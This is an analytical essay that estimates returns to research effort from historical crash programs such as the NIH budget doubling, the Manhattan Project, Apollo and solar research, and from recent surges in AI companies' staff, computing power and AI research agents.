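Funding for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, calculate that the real increase was 76% using consumer prices, or 66% using an index of biomedical research costs. The increase was too small to count as a crash program, but researchers have studied it more closely than any of the crash programs.

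Most of the money paid for research of some kind. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compares 2003 with the average for 1995 to 1998. The budget had grown 83% after inflation, the number of grants 47% and the size of the average grant 23%. Applications rose 43%, so scientists were about as likely to win a grant as before.

The effect on output is harder to find. In *Is the NIH budget saturated?*, the physiologist Frederick Sachs counted papers that matched keywords such as "biology" and "neuron". American papers on neurons grew 2.9% a year before the NIH budget doubled and 3.6% a year from 1999 to 2005. By 2005 there were about 4% more of these papers than the earlier trend would have produced, while the budget was about 50% above its own earlier trend. If papers measured progress, the implied λ would be only about 0.1.

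That figure is almost certainly too low. Other funders paid for some of these papers, results can take years to appear, and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality. Sachs considered a delay but thought it would have to exceed ten years, much longer than the three to five years a grant lasts. Lauer (2025) found that papers in basic science increased after the doubling, though more slowly than papers on human subjects. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that more and better science is possible, but they found no clear evidence of it. They point out that biology and medicine received a larger share of the research budget but did not produce a larger share of American scientific articles.

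Studies of individual scientists are no more encouraging. Hur and colleagues used surveys from before and during the doubling, covering 3,669 postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary jobs). During the doubling, postdocs stayed longer in these jobs but did not publish more, except for foreigners with permanent residence. The total number of papers could still have risen, since there were more postdocs.

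Lerchenmueller (2018), in *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, compared winners of a first major grant with similar scientists who had not yet won one. Grants awarded near the end of the budget doubling did less for their winners than grants awarded before it, with 14% fewer papers over the next five years and 16% fewer citations to those papers. The research was also less novel, especially among the strongest scientists. Lerchenmueller concludes that easy money led them to choose safer projects. But most of those five years came after the budget had stopped growing, when winners had to worry about renewing their grants, which could also have made them cautious.

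### When the money stopped growing

Congress barely increased the NIH budget after 2003, and by 2007 it could pay for 11% less research than in 2004. Freeman and Van Reenen give the consequences for the agency's standard grant, which supports one scientist's team:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from people new to NIH funding | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Share funded | 22% | 21% | 15% |
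| Applications from previous grant holders | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Share funded | 35% | 35% | 24% |

Scientists responded to worse odds by applying more often, which took time away from research and overloaded the reviewers. In 1998, 61% of successful newcomers won with their original proposal. By 2007, only 28% did, and the rest had to revise and resubmit.

Young researchers suffered most. In the 1970s about three quarters of postdocs in the field found academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% of the postdocs added in the 2000s to find academic research positions. The average age of researchers winning their first standard grant rose from 35 in 1970 to almost 43 in 2005, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology. Most of that increase came before the doubling, which did not reverse it.

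Freeman and Van Reenen explain the slump with a formula that economists normally apply to factories and machines:

K_t = I_t + (1 − δ)K_(t−1)

Suppose a field has 100 scientists, 5% leave each year, and the government wants 150 within five years. The field needed 5 entrants a year to stay the same size, but now it needs between 15 and 17. Once it reaches 150, it needs only 7.5 a year to stay there. Because training is slow, many of the people the surge attracted finish their degrees just as openings fall.

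Freeman and Van Reenen's other argument is that rapid growth raises adjustment costs, such as the disruption of hiring staff and equipping laboratories. They assume that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If these costs rise with the square of each year's growth, spreading an expansion over ten years instead of five halves their total. They therefore recommend slow, steady growth. This advice suits funders without a deadline, unlike those of the Manhattan Project, who needed a bomb before the war ended.

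In *Doubling Down*, Sampat (2024) calls the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best" and says the agency didn't change how it chose projects. Critics had long complained that its reviewers preferred safe proposals and established scientists. Sampat suspects that putting more money through the same process was bad for innovative research.

### How well the explanations fit

The Congressional Research Service attributes the difference between energy research and the Manhattan and Apollo projects largely to goals and customers. The bomb and the Moon landing were single, definite goals, whereas energy research was supposed to provide a variety of energy sources, succeed commercially and protect the environment, aims that often conflicted. But a definite goal did not guarantee success. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had a numerical target and a deadline, and it did worse than almost anything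 else in the energy program, while research on efficient buildings had no famous target and repaid its cost several times over.

The need to compete for customers explains more of the disappointments. Unlike the bomb and the Saturn V, synthetic fuel and Japan's logic machines had to compete in a market, the fuel against oil and the machines against ordinary workstations. Both lost to rivals that became cheaper. A product can fail this way even if the research behind it went well, so poor sales are not evidence of a low λ. This explanation does not work for cancer, where doctors and patients were eager for anything effective, or for Strategic Computing, whose customer was the military.

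Those two programs fit the idea that the science was immature. That is easy to conclude afterward about any failed program, so warnings from the time, like Spiegelman's, are stronger evidence. Immature science doesn't explain the trouble with synthetic fuels, because Germany had made large amounts of fuel from coal during the Second World War. The obstacles in the 1980s were cost and scale.

Supporters of a disappointing program usually blame too little money, or money for too short a time. The solar record gives this explanation some support, since progress slowed when the first project ended. The breeder reactor is a counterexample, with 18 years of generous funding and no commercial success. The Fifth Generation project also ran for its full ten years. In several cases the disappointment came first and led to the cuts. Congress cut the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's funds by nearly half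 in 1984 because the corporation had so little to show after four years.

### Results that came late

Some of these programs look better the later they are judged. The solar project aimed for panels costing 50 cents a watt by 1986 (about $2 in 2008 dollars). In 1985 panels cost more than four times the target, and a reviewer would have had to call the project a failure. American manufacturers reached the target in about 2008. O'Connor and colleagues estimate that panels would have cost $5.27 a watt by then without any of the government's research since 1975. They attribute about two thirds of the difference between that figure and the actual price to the first ten years of research.

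Medical research may have similar delays. In a 2025 study, the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues asked which NIH grants from 1980 to 2007 would have disappeared if the budget had been 40% smaller. They assumed these were the 40% that reviewers had ranked lowest. Times Higher Education's *'Alternative history' shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* (2025) reports that about half of the drugs developed in the United States have links to research funded by such grants. Reversing a 40% cut takes a 67% increase, so these are roughly the grants that a surge like the doubling adds. A link does not prove that the drug depended on the grant. In Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut*, Azoulay says people should take the analysis seriously, even if not literally.

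Late results are also harder to credit to the original surge, because more of other people's work has gone into them by then. Between 1985 and 2008, Japan and Germany subsidized solar panel purchases, which paid for larger factories and lowered costs everywhere. Cancer genetics benefited from decades of further funding and from much better laboratory equipment.

Delay reduces what a program is worth. O'Connor and colleagues find that government research on solar panels returned $3.24 per dollar spent if they discount later benefits by 3% a year, but only $1.83 at 7%. In 1973 the government wanted protection from the next oil shock, but when it came in 1979, American companies were still making very few solar panels.

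## What do surges inside AI research itself show?

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the leading companies in AI, the field that the forecasts describe, multiplied their staff and computing power several times over within a few years. This growth was fast but fairly steady, so it gives better evidence on r than on λ. A more abrupt change followed in 2026, when AI systems took over part of the research. Several groups have since run experiments in which the number of artificial researchers jumps suddenly.

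### OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025

Besides their estimates from publication counts, Ho and Whitfill made one from OpenAI's growth. They put the growth of its spending on computing power at about 3.7-fold a year (e^1.3, a continuous growth rate of 1.3). Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year (a rate of 0.85). For output, they used the training efficiency of language models, which improved about threefold a year (a rate of 1.1).

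To combine computing and staff into one measure of effort, they weighted each by its share of the research budget. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing, which gives computing a share of 59%. A fuller accounting, which included the company shares that staff receive, gave about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill settled on two thirds:

growth of effort = 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85 = 1.15

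r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

At that rate, research effort grows about 30-fold in three years, a little more than OSRD's spending grew during the war. Efficiency grew almost as fast as research effort, so r is just below the threshold of 1.

This r includes the benefit of extra computing power, which would not be available in a software-only explosion. Ho and Whitfill therefore assumed a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which effort equals computing power to the power 2/3 times the number of researchers to the power 1/3. If computing power stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by only 26%, and multiplying it by a thousand raises effort tenfold. The returns to researchers alone are then a third of 0.96, or 0.32. The same adjustment lowers their publication-based estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6.

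The size of the cut depends on how well researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. The Cobb-Douglas function is a middle case. If every advance needed proportionally more experiments, progress would soon track computing power, and no value of r would produce an explosion. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can compensate, using the companies' spending. They got opposite answers depending on whether they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody knows whether they have to.

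Two other problems probably make the company-based r too low. First, OpenAI also uses ideas from outside researchers, whose numbers and computing power have grown more slowly than its own, so the effort behind its progress grew by less than 1.15 a year. Second, dividing one growth rate by the other is exact only if progress runs at a constant pace. If progress was speeding up, the latest effort had not yet had its full effect. Ho and Whitfill suspect that progress did speed up when companies learned to train models that reason at length before answering.

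### The same series in 2026

Most of the newer input figures are close to Ho and Whitfill's. The computing figures come from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's recent findings, and the rest come from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

| Yearly growth | Ho and Whitfill | Newer estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | 3.7-fold (OpenAI) | 4-fold (Anthropic), 3-fold (OpenAI) |
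| Staff | 2.3-fold (OpenAI) | 2- to 3-fold (leading companies, 2023–25) |
| Training efficiency | 3-fold | 3.5-fold or 10-fold, counting all stages of training |

The output figure is now the most uncertain of the three. With effort growing at 1.15 a year, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would put r at 2.0, or 0.67 with computing power fixed. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate smaller gains, 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs and only 1.5-fold in small ones. The difference between large and small runs supports the concern that estimates of r attribute to research progress that depended on growing computing power.

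These companies' spending is also large relative to the economy. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Over a full year, that quarterly rate would be roughly 0.13% of US GDP, about a third of the share that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took at their peaks. Much of this computing serves customers, so only part of the spending goes to research. Chan and colleagues claim that AI companies together deploy more capital, relative to GDP, than both programs combined, but they cite a post by the investor Tomasz Tunguz rather than official statistics.

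### AI systems join the staff

One sign of a second surge is that, by August 2026, Anthropic's systems were doing 26% of the company's research work with only broad supervision. Chan and colleagues report that the share of the company's approved code written by these systems rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. At OpenAI, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. That is about half the $1,200 daily cost of a junior researcher paid $150 an hour.

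OpenAI also announced in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This looks like the sudden jump needed to estimate λ, but it has the same weakness as the Manhattan Project's early budgets. OpenAI did not publish the level, so the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.1% to 10%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any company spends on running AI systems for research.

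It is also hard to judge from company statements what the systems can do alone. The Decoder reports that OpenAI claims its model GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of a smaller model's training from a fairly vague instruction. Yet in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated none of the new models "High" for AI self-improvement on its own risk scale.

### Has progress sped up?

Code output has grown much faster than research output. The number of lines each Anthropic engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. METR (2026) suggests why research output may not have risen as much. AI systems may write longer code for the same job, and they speed people up most on low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Anthropic staff who used the model Claude Mythos Preview estimated that it made them about four times as productive,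 but the company put the overall speed-up of its research at "well short of" twofold.

Anthropic thought that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts this and guesses that people working five times as fast would be enough. The METR note guesses 3.5 times. If only labor increases, the formula for implied λ gives 0.19 for Anthropic's figure, 0.43 for Redwood's and 0.55 for METR's. Ho and Whitfill's formula gives 0.33 if λ is 1, which means doubling the pace would take an eightfold increase in labor. None of these figures is a measurement, but they show how much informed people disagree about the quantity that matters most.

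A more direct approach is to look for a break in the trend of AI capabilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's own estimates of how fast its models' scores rose on this index. If the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or by a factor of 1.9. If it is placed at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or by a factor of 4.3. The second estimate covers only the two months before Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so one unusually good model could account for it. Mythos Preview may also have been larger than its predecessors, in which case part of the jump came from more computing power rather than faster research.

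Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how large the productivity gain would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, because efficiency and inputs both roughly tripled each year. Past models gained about 6.5 index points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, and they assume that better algorithms help as much as more computing. Each index point must therefore add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the gain was 9% a point,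 below the 15% threshold.

The fourfold figure is probably too high. If the gain was only twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, it was about 4% per point. Research also needs computing power, so a gain in people's productivity raises total effort by less.

The threshold is equally uncertain, however. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate that covers only the first stage of training. Replacing it with the tenfold estimate, while leaving inputs unchanged, doubles the returns to research and cuts the threshold to about 7%. The 9% figure would then exceed the threshold, but the 4% figure would not. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the gain per point has been rising. Two of them, writing for METR, concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

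### Tests of AI systems as researchers

If AI systems mainly repeat what people have already done, counting them as additional researchers overstates the increase in research effort. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists a lack of creativity and judgment among the current limitations of AI agents in open-ended research, as opposed to tasks with easily checked results.

Models do better when each small improvement can be measured. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips (GPUs). Between May 2024 and April 2026, programmers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) estimated from interviews and code records that this took about 1,650 hours of human work. In the later part of the contest, each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, and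 that amount stayed flat while the training time halved. In the research production function, this would mean a β near zero, though METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The best two made training 1% to 1.5% faster, while $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster. The apparent gains from two older models were just random variation. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, because experiments usually took up 70% to 90% of the models' budget, while the human figure leaves out the much smaller sums that people spent on GPUs. But cheaper experiments would not have changed how soon the models' gains ran out.

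Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a more favorable result on a related contest, which counts training steps instead of time. It covers 153 runs of 18 models, without internet access, from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps after one day and 2,726 after nearly nine, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. The second half of that improvement took almost eight times as long as the first. Only one agent was at work, so crowding can't explain the slowdown. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

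AI could therefore greatly speed up some parts of research without causing a lasting acceleration. Suppose training costs divide equally between two processes and AI systems can improve only one. Even if they made that process free, total costs would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary speedup a growth spurt, and expect it wherever AI systems are much better at some research tasks than others.

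### More agents on the same problem

Trammell suggested the NanoGPT speedrun as a task for the agents in the proposed experiment with growing groups. The experiment would also test whether better coordination tools let larger groups remain useful. No published study has yet done all of this on AI research, but several have done parts of it.

*Agensh* (2026) has the widest range of team sizes. Its agents tried to rebuild existing software within six hours, and the score was the share of tests their version passed. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, the results were:

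| Agents | Tests passed | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% | – |
| 128 | 50.9% | 2.4 points |
| 1,024 | 55.1% | 1.4 points |

The gains shrank with each doubling, so returns were weaker than a power law and even weaker than a logarithmic curve, in which each doubling adds the same amount. But rebuilding a known program is engineering rather than research, and the gains may have shrunk because the tests still failing at the end were the hardest ones.

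In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), returns also diminished quickly when agents worked separately. Depending on the task, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. They would have achieved only 28% if scores rose in proportion to effort to the power 0.75, and 65% if scores rose with the logarithm of effort.

These results don't estimate λ, because a score after a fixed period reflects both crowding and the growing difficulty of the problem, which Trammell wanted to separate. Measuring how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same result would avoid this problem, as it does for crash programs with a single goal. *Agensh* found that larger teams reach a given score sooner, so such experiments could yield an estimate of λ.

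Organization made a clear difference. When agents in the parallel-teams study could share their work in groups, each agent added between the tenth and the twentieth raised the score by 1.27%, twice the gain from adding agents that worked alone. With 100 agents, teams of intermediate size did best. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with specialized roles and shared results produced code for AI chips that had 1.9% to 27.5% lower latency than code from independent agents. These results fit Trammell's idea that better coordination raises the limit on how much effort is useful.

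In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents did no better than one at improving the training of a small language model, the task most like AI research. They did better on the other three tasks, by 21% on one of them. Progress flattened as the agents' sessions grew longer, even when they could communicate, and clearing their working memory helped. This plateau is a limitation of the agents, so it might disappear with better models.

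*AIRA_2* (2026) fitted the performance of research agents with a formula that uses the logarithms of the number of agents and the time they have. The researchers chose this form in advance because it has diminishing returns and levels off at a perfect score. A good fit therefore shows that a logarithm can describe the results, but not that it does so better than a power law would.

The largest deployments so far have no comparison group. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes how OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with about 10,000 agents working at once. Human researchers moved agents between versions of the problem and passed ideas between groups. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so the speed-up from using many is as uncertain as the Manhattan Project's. Anthropic compared teams of one to a hundred agents on 24-hour tasks and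 found diminishing returns to adding agents.

### Varying the computing power

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. This would directly measure how far researchers can make up for scarce computing power, which Ho and Whitfill only assume in their Cobb-Douglas formula. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also varying the number of researchers at random. That would be expensive, so they suggest using cheaper AI agents in place of the human teams. It would be cheaper still for companies to ask their managers how much faster progress would be with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

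No company appears to have published a randomized trial of this kind. The nearest experiment, in *AutoScientists* (2026), gave the same team of agents one, two or four GPUs for experiments on training a small language model. More GPUs made the team faster, but less than proportionally. Each experiment needed only a few minutes of GPU time, and the time the agents spent reasoning and handling files did not shrink.

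Results from small models may understate how much computing power AI research needs. METR interviewed two NanoGPT contributors, one of whom said that ideas had been the bottleneck. Each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, whereas a single test of a new training method at a leading company can cost millions of dollars. An experiment on NanoGPT could therefore show how well many researchers work together, but not how much computing power they would need at the frontier.

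## Can a returns estimate be read off these episodes?

Five of the episodes have both a measure of effort and some estimate of how long the same progress would otherwise have taken. Dividing the logarithm of the speed-up by the logarithm of the input factor k gives an implied λ for each. The values in the table are illustrative, calculated from the figures already given for each episode. The ranges show only how far λ moves when one defensible choice replaces another, and are not confidence intervals.

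| Episode | k | Speed-up | λ at low k, low speed-up | λ at low k, high speed-up | λ at high k, low speed-up | λ at high k, high speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1941–45 | 50 to 1,600 | 2.1 to 5.0 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| MIT's radar laboratory, 1940–45 | 20 to 200 | 2 to 5 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Apollo, 1961–69 | 2.3 to 5.0 | 1.24 to 4.7 | 0.26 | 1.86 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
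| Solar panels, 1975–85 | 3 to 42 | 1.5 to 2.2 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| COVID-19 vaccine, 2020 | 10 to 100 | 2 to 4.4 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

For the bomb, the low k includes only the running costs of research, and the high k includes all spending. The low speed-up assumes that somebody else would have built the first bomb in 1949, and the high one assumes 1960. The vaccine's low k is ten, because there were ten times as many clinical trials as the market predicted, and its high k is the growth in papers. Its high speed-up comes from the comparison with the mumps vaccine. The low speed-ups for radar, solar panels and the vaccine are guesses, because the only estimates come from people with a stake in the program or from a very different vaccine.

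Any λ between 0.15 and 0.41 fits all five rows. This range is well below the 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, but several of the likely errors affect most of the rows in the same direction, so the agreement among the rows is weak evidence.

### The Apollo row, step by step

NASA and its contractors had 18,400 scientists and engineers in June 1961 and an average of 70,800 over the fiscal years 1962 to 1968, so k is 3.85. It falls to 2.3, the table's lower figure, if NASA would have grown by another 70% without a Moon program, as it had in the year before Kennedy's speech. Using the peak instead of the average gives the higher figure, 5.0.

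Comparing budgets gives a similar result. According to Astronautix's *NASA's Ten-Year Plan presented to Congress*, the head of NASA told senators in March 1960 that the agency's existing plan would cost more than $1 billion in a single fiscal year. Appropriations from 1962 to 1968 averaged $4.4 billion a year, at most 4.4 times that amount.

The landing came 8.15 years after the speech. If the "beyond 1970" in the ten-year plan by NASA meant the middle of 1971, the wait from May 1961 would have been 10.1 years:

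speed-up = 10.1 / 8.15 = 1.24

implied λ = ln(1.24) / ln(3.85) = 0.215 / 1.348 = 0.16

A landing in mid-1975 would raise λ to 0.41, one at the start of 1985 to 0.79, and one at the start of 2000 to 1.15. The estimated response to effort therefore ranges from almost none to more than proportional, depending only on a guess about politics.

The 1971 date is probably too early, because planners were too optimistic even about the fast program. American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position* relates that NASA's first target for that program was 1967, and it took about a third longer than planned. If the slow program had slipped in proportion, the landing would have come in late 1974 and λ would be 0.37.

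The slow program also had no promised funding. The 1975 date comes from NASA's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960), and an editorial note to that report quotes Eisenhower as unwilling to "hock his jewels" for such a voyage, as the Spanish monarchs had done for Columbus.

Each doubling of the assumed wait adds 0.51 to λ here, but only 0.18 for the bomb, using the low estimate of 50 for k. For the largest surges, λ is least sensitive to the assumed wait, but k is hardest to estimate.

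### What the comparison program would have spent

Estimates of how much the Manhattan Project sped up the bomb compare it with a rival crash program that started later, but the formula assumes a comparison with a field that stays at its old level of effort. Compared with a rival as large as the Soviet project, k is close to 1, and the rival's finishing date mostly reflects when it started. Using that date with a k of 50 or more makes the estimate of λ too low.

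The estimate is very different if we assume that effort would have stayed at its old level. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts US spending at $15 million in the three years before September 1942 and $1.8 billion in the three years after, a 120-fold increase. Plutonium was the cheaper route to a bomb, at about $464 million ($390 million for Hanford and $74 million for Los Alamos). At the earlier rate of $5 million a year, the government would have taken 93 years to spend that much. The project actually took 2.8 years from September 1942, so it went 33 times as fast, which implies a λ of 0.73.

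This figure mostly reflects how much faster construction goes with more money. A government with twice the money can build a given set of plants in about half the time, at least until it runs short of workers or steel. So any program that spends most of its budget on plants will appear to have a λ near 1 by this method, even if doubling the number of physicists would not have solved the scientific problems any faster. The same program gives a λ of about 0.2 or about 0.7, depending on the comparison, and neither value isolates the returns to research.

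### What counts as effort

Excluding the factories from k raises λ. Ord attributes only 8% of the bomb's cost to theoretical and practical scientific work, or about $49 million a year. If all of the earlier $5 million a year went to science, research effort rose only tenfold. Counting from September 1942, the speed-up is 2.5 for a rival bomb in 1949 and 6.1 for one in 1960, so λ is between 0.40 and 0.79. These values are about twice those in the table for low k.

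Tenfold is probably too low, however, because Ord's starting level already includes part of the surge. Officials had approved only about $300,000 by November 1941, so most of the $15 million must have been spent after they decided on an all-out effort.

Counting buildings or higher salaries as research effort makes the estimate of λ too low, but leaving out the buildings can make it too high. The Manhattan Project saved time partly by building several kinds of plant at once, and an estimate that leaves out the plants credits all of that saving to the laboratories.

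A count of scientists would avoid some of these problems, but no one on the project made one. Ord reports an estimate from the Atomic Heritage Foundation of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists over the whole program, which is 80 to 130 times the roughly 75 people the 1941 budget could have paid. Even this ratio may overstate the increase that mattered. Ord distinguishes "insight", the sudden progress that very talented people make, from "grind", the steady progress that money and less skilled labor can buy, and thinks no country could have found many more elite scientists before the war ended. If insight determined the speed of progress and its supply only tripled, the table's speed-ups for the bomb would imply a λ between 0.68 and 1.46.

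### Which programs governments start

Governments tend to launch crash programs just after success starts to look closer. Suppose a goal is 20 years away, a discovery cuts the wait to 10, and the government then increases effort tenfold and finishes in 3.2 years. The true λ is 0.50, but an analyst who still uses the 20-year wait would calculate 0.80.

The bomb fits this pattern, since the American decision followed the British calculations. Apollo also fits to some extent. The space historian John Logsdon points out that NASA's planners chose a Moon landing as their goal in mid-1959, almost two years before Kennedy did, based on its technical merits and without political guidance. Kennedy chose from options that engineers had already examined.

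Chance also influenced the timing, which reduces this bias. In a history of the Manhattan Project, Wellerstein calls the wartime bomb an improbable outcome. Vannevar Bush took the proposal straight to Roosevelt, who apparently consulted nobody else, and a more bureaucratic process might easily have delayed or stopped it. In early 1942, the German army decided against building a bomb, which it judged feasible but too slow, costly and risky.

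Germany is a poor comparison group because its circumstances were too different from those of the United States. Popp, de Klerk and Reed conclude in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's technical and economic means.

Selective memory raises the estimate of λ further. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, found calls for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for causes from cancer to nutritional supplements. People rarely cite energy research in this way, although the Congressional Research Service puts the cost of that research from 1974 to 2008 at $118 billion in 2008 dollars, almost exactly as much as the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined.

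Levin and Maas cite only completed projects when they argue that general AI will probably become achievable through large-scale engineering at some point. Their examples, which they consider the most comparable projects, are the atomic bomb, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, a gravitational-wave observatory and the Large Hadron Collider. They also allow that nine out of ten crash programs for AI might be premature. If nine programs that each raised effort tenfold achieved nothing and a tenth reached its goal five times sooner, the famous success alone would give a λ of 0.70, while the average over all ten would be 0.07.

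### Borrowed people, old knowledge and the choice of index

When a program takes its staff from other fields, an estimate of λ can be accurate for the program and still overstate the gain to research as a whole. Suppose a field grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 by drawing 900 from other fields that employ 9,000. At λ = 0.5, the growing field progresses 3.2 times as fast and the other fields slow down by 5%, a loss few people would notice in any one field.

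The bomb project also displaced other work. Wellerstein cites an estimate that it was taking more than half of the Army's construction labor and steel production in 1943.

Knowledge from before the surge does not bias the estimate if the comparison program has it too. A slower Moon program, for example, would also have had the F-1 engine. But the developers of the mumps vaccine had no mRNA methods, so comparing the COVID-19 vaccine with theirs makes the estimate of λ too high.

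A head start also makes the result harder to apply to other programs. A program without Apollo's years of earlier engine work would have had to do that work first, so the same increase in effort would have sped it up less.

The choice of technology index can raise or lower the estimate of λ. With k at 50, the 7,000-year jump that AI Impacts found in explosive power per kilogram implies a λ of 1.9, while the lack of a clear gain in energy per dollar implies a λ near zero. Explosive power per kilogram also kept rising after the project ended. By 1960, according to Grace, the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as TNT, over a thousand times the 1945 figure.

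Estimating λ from a program with a fixed goal requires no index, but applying that estimate to technology in general overstates the returns, as Apollo's small effect on productivity suggests.

### Was the problem ready?

Levin and Maas raise the deeper difficulty that λ may change as a problem matures. They use "surface area" to mean how easily a problem divides into parts that many people can work on at once. While the surface area is small, progress depends on a series of theoretical breakthroughs by a few outstanding thinkers, and hiring many PhDs does little to speed it up. The surface area grows as researchers break the problem into well-defined sub-problems. Levin and Maas use "runway" to mean the stage at which a massively funded engineering project could finish the rest within a few years.

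Their main example is the bomb. They argue that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, a hundred times the Manhattan Project's peak share, and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody would have known how to allocate the money. By 1942 there was a roadmap, and engineers could work in parallel on separate problems such as enriching uranium.

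The claim is almost certainly right, but it does not require a theory of readiness. The first test came 31 months after the first chain reaction, which suggests that the need to do some steps in sequence could alone have ruled out a bomb by 1935. It is harder to say whether the money could have produced one by 1940. Enrico Fermi's team split uranium in 1934 without realizing it, and Ord notes that scientists missed the correct explanation for four years, although the chemist Ida Noddack had suggested it in 1934. If more chemists had checked the result, they might have found the explanation sooner.

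Later events better support Levin and Maas. Only two people had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before the news of fission, but three physicists thought of it independently within about a week afterward. The idea was hard to reach until an earlier step, the discovery of fission, made it easy.

More effort cannot make up for the lack of a roadmap by trying every possibility. Trammell gives the extreme example of an AI model with ten trillion one-bit parameters. Just storing every possible version of it would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

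If the returns to extra effort depend on how ready a field is, an estimate from a well-timed program will overstate λ for the field as a whole. Suppose a goal needs ten years of theory, which extra people can't speed up, and then 20 years of work with λ = 0.75. Increasing effort tenfold from the beginning cuts the total from 30 years to 13.6, which implies a λ of 0.34. A government that started its program after the theory was finished would measure a λ of 0.75.

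One reply is that λ may be stable once a problem is well defined, in which case estimates from past crash programs would carry over to other problems at the same stage. Levin and Maas come close to this view, since they expect more funding to speed up work on the runway. They envisage 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects shortening a path of more than a decade to between 3.5 and eight years. Cutting ten years to 3.5 requires a λ of 0.46 with ten times the resources, or 0.23 with a hundred times. Every row of the table is consistent with both values except the bomb's, which is consistent only with 0.23.

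But the 1942 "roadmap" for the bomb had gaps. Gosling writes that at first no one had any idea of the engineering difficulties ahead. According to Ord, the Americans went two years without considering a fast-neutron bomb, the only kind of uranium bomb that works, until the British told them about it. Ord suspects that the Americans might have given up on plutonium if they had foreseen the need for implosion. The program succeeded partly because it had enough money and people to fill in the gaps as it went.

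Readiness is also hard to judge in advance, and afterward it is tempting to infer it from whether the program succeeded. Levin and Maas concede that surface area can't be measured precisely, but they propose signs of it, including several parallel ways around each obstacle, quick feedback from experiments, and scientists who know how to spend a much larger budget.

The last sign would have been misleading in 1940, when the American uranium program was slow to spend even its first $6,000. Poor management explains at least part of the delay. Ord reports that the program's head filed away the British findings in 1941 without showing them to the scientists.

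Ord's diagram of the bomb's prerequisites is a more systematic attempt. It separates steps that were all necessary from steps that were alternatives, and rates the difficulty of each. Ord drew it in hindsight, so a similar diagram drawn before a program starts would allow a fairer test of whether readiness predicts λ.

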